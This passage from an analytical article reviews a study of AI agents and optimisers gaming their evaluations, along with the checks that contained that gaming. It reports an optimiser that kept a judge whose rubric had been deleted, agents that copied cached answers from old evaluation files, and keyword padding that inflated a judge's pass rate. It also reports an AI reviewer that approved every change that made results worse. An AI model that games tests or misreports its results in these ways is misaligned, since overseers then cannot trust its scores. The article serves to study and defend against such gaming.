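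The keyword-filled paragraph described earlier raised one judge's pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. Other failures came from the program around the judge. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced a code judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program couldn't read the judge's new output, so it gave everything a default score of 3 out of 5. This was closer to the reference scores, on average, than the original judge's mixture of 4s and 5s. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the optimiser selected the version with no rubric.

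Some agents also found the expected answers in files left over from previous evaluations and copied them. They passed all 47 cases in a contract test, while the same agent without file access passed 68.1 per cent. A defective case exposed the cheating. Its reference answer treated an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation of the contract, so an agent that passed it must have seen the answer.

Trusted human records also caused problems when a bug in the software that imported reviewers' decisions marked some faulty contracts as compliant. An agent that correctly noticed missing tax clauses therefore appeared wrong, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. Outcome rewards carry the same risk, because records that are independent of the agent can still be wrong.

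### The checks that contained the gaming

The developers kept the AI judge but no longer let it approve a change alone. They ran agents in a sealed environment without access to old results. They also divided the work so that the model proposing a change could not apply it.

Before a second AI model reviewed each change, a program limited how many instructions and examples the change could add. It also searched the change for commands to read files or run programs, and confirmed that the new instructions still produced output in the right format. The program rejected any change that failed one of these checks, and the reviewer could not overrule the rejection. After a change went in, the program tested the agent again and restored the old instructions if the pass rate had fallen. Prompted by the accident with the full stop, the developers also made impossible cases a permanent part of the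 tests, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

Over about 50 rounds, the paper counts 13 rejections or reversals:

- **Worse results after the change:** 6
- **Instructions to use forbidden tools:** 3
- **Too many added examples:** 2
- **Deleted rubric:** 1
- **Passing an impossible case:** 1

The AI reviewer approved all six changes that made results worse, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. This is good evidence for testing changes instead of relying on a reviewer's opinion of their text. However, the total of 13 is somewhat too high, because the paper says elsewhere that only a human audit caught the deleted rubric.

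These checks stop some tricks better than others. Removing file access prevents agents from copying cached answers. Retesting does not expose flattering keywords if the same judge marks the new test, because the keywords work there too. The developers also kept some cases hidden from the optimiser. In their largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the visible cases and 10.5 on the hidden ones. There were only 19 hidden cases, so the gain there was two more passes.

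### Observations without a control group

A list of blocked changes does not measure how much the product improved. The developers did not run the same optimiser without the checks over the same period, and they did not count how many good changes the checks rejected. At least some rejections were avoidable, because the optimiser's instructions allowed three new examples per round while the program rejected any change that added more than one.

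Developers usually change a reward when results look bad, and unusually bad results tend to improve anyway. Suppose a website averages 50 sign-ups a week, but the number varies by chance from 40 to 60. If the owner switches to an outcome reward after a week with 40, sign-ups will probably rise the next week even if the new reward does nothing. This is one reason to be cautious about the improvement Park and Choi saw in the web service they observed. The developers might also have fixed other things at the same time.

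Published incidents are also weak evidence of how common gaming is. Cursor reported two cases, but a company can report only the cases it notices, and it may not publish all of those. A competitor that reports none may have a better reward, or it may monitor less effectively.

Random assignment solves the problem of timing, but a test still provides evidence only about the versions it compares. Cursor's A/B test is evidence that its updated model did better, and Meta's test is evidence that AdLlama did better than a model trained by imitation. Neither company compared outcome rewards with an ordinary judge. To do that, a developer would train two copies of one model for the same number of updates, one on a judge's scores and the other on outcomes, and assign users to them at random. The developer would then compare the copies on a later result that neither reward included, such as how much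 of their code was still in use, without serious faults, after three months.
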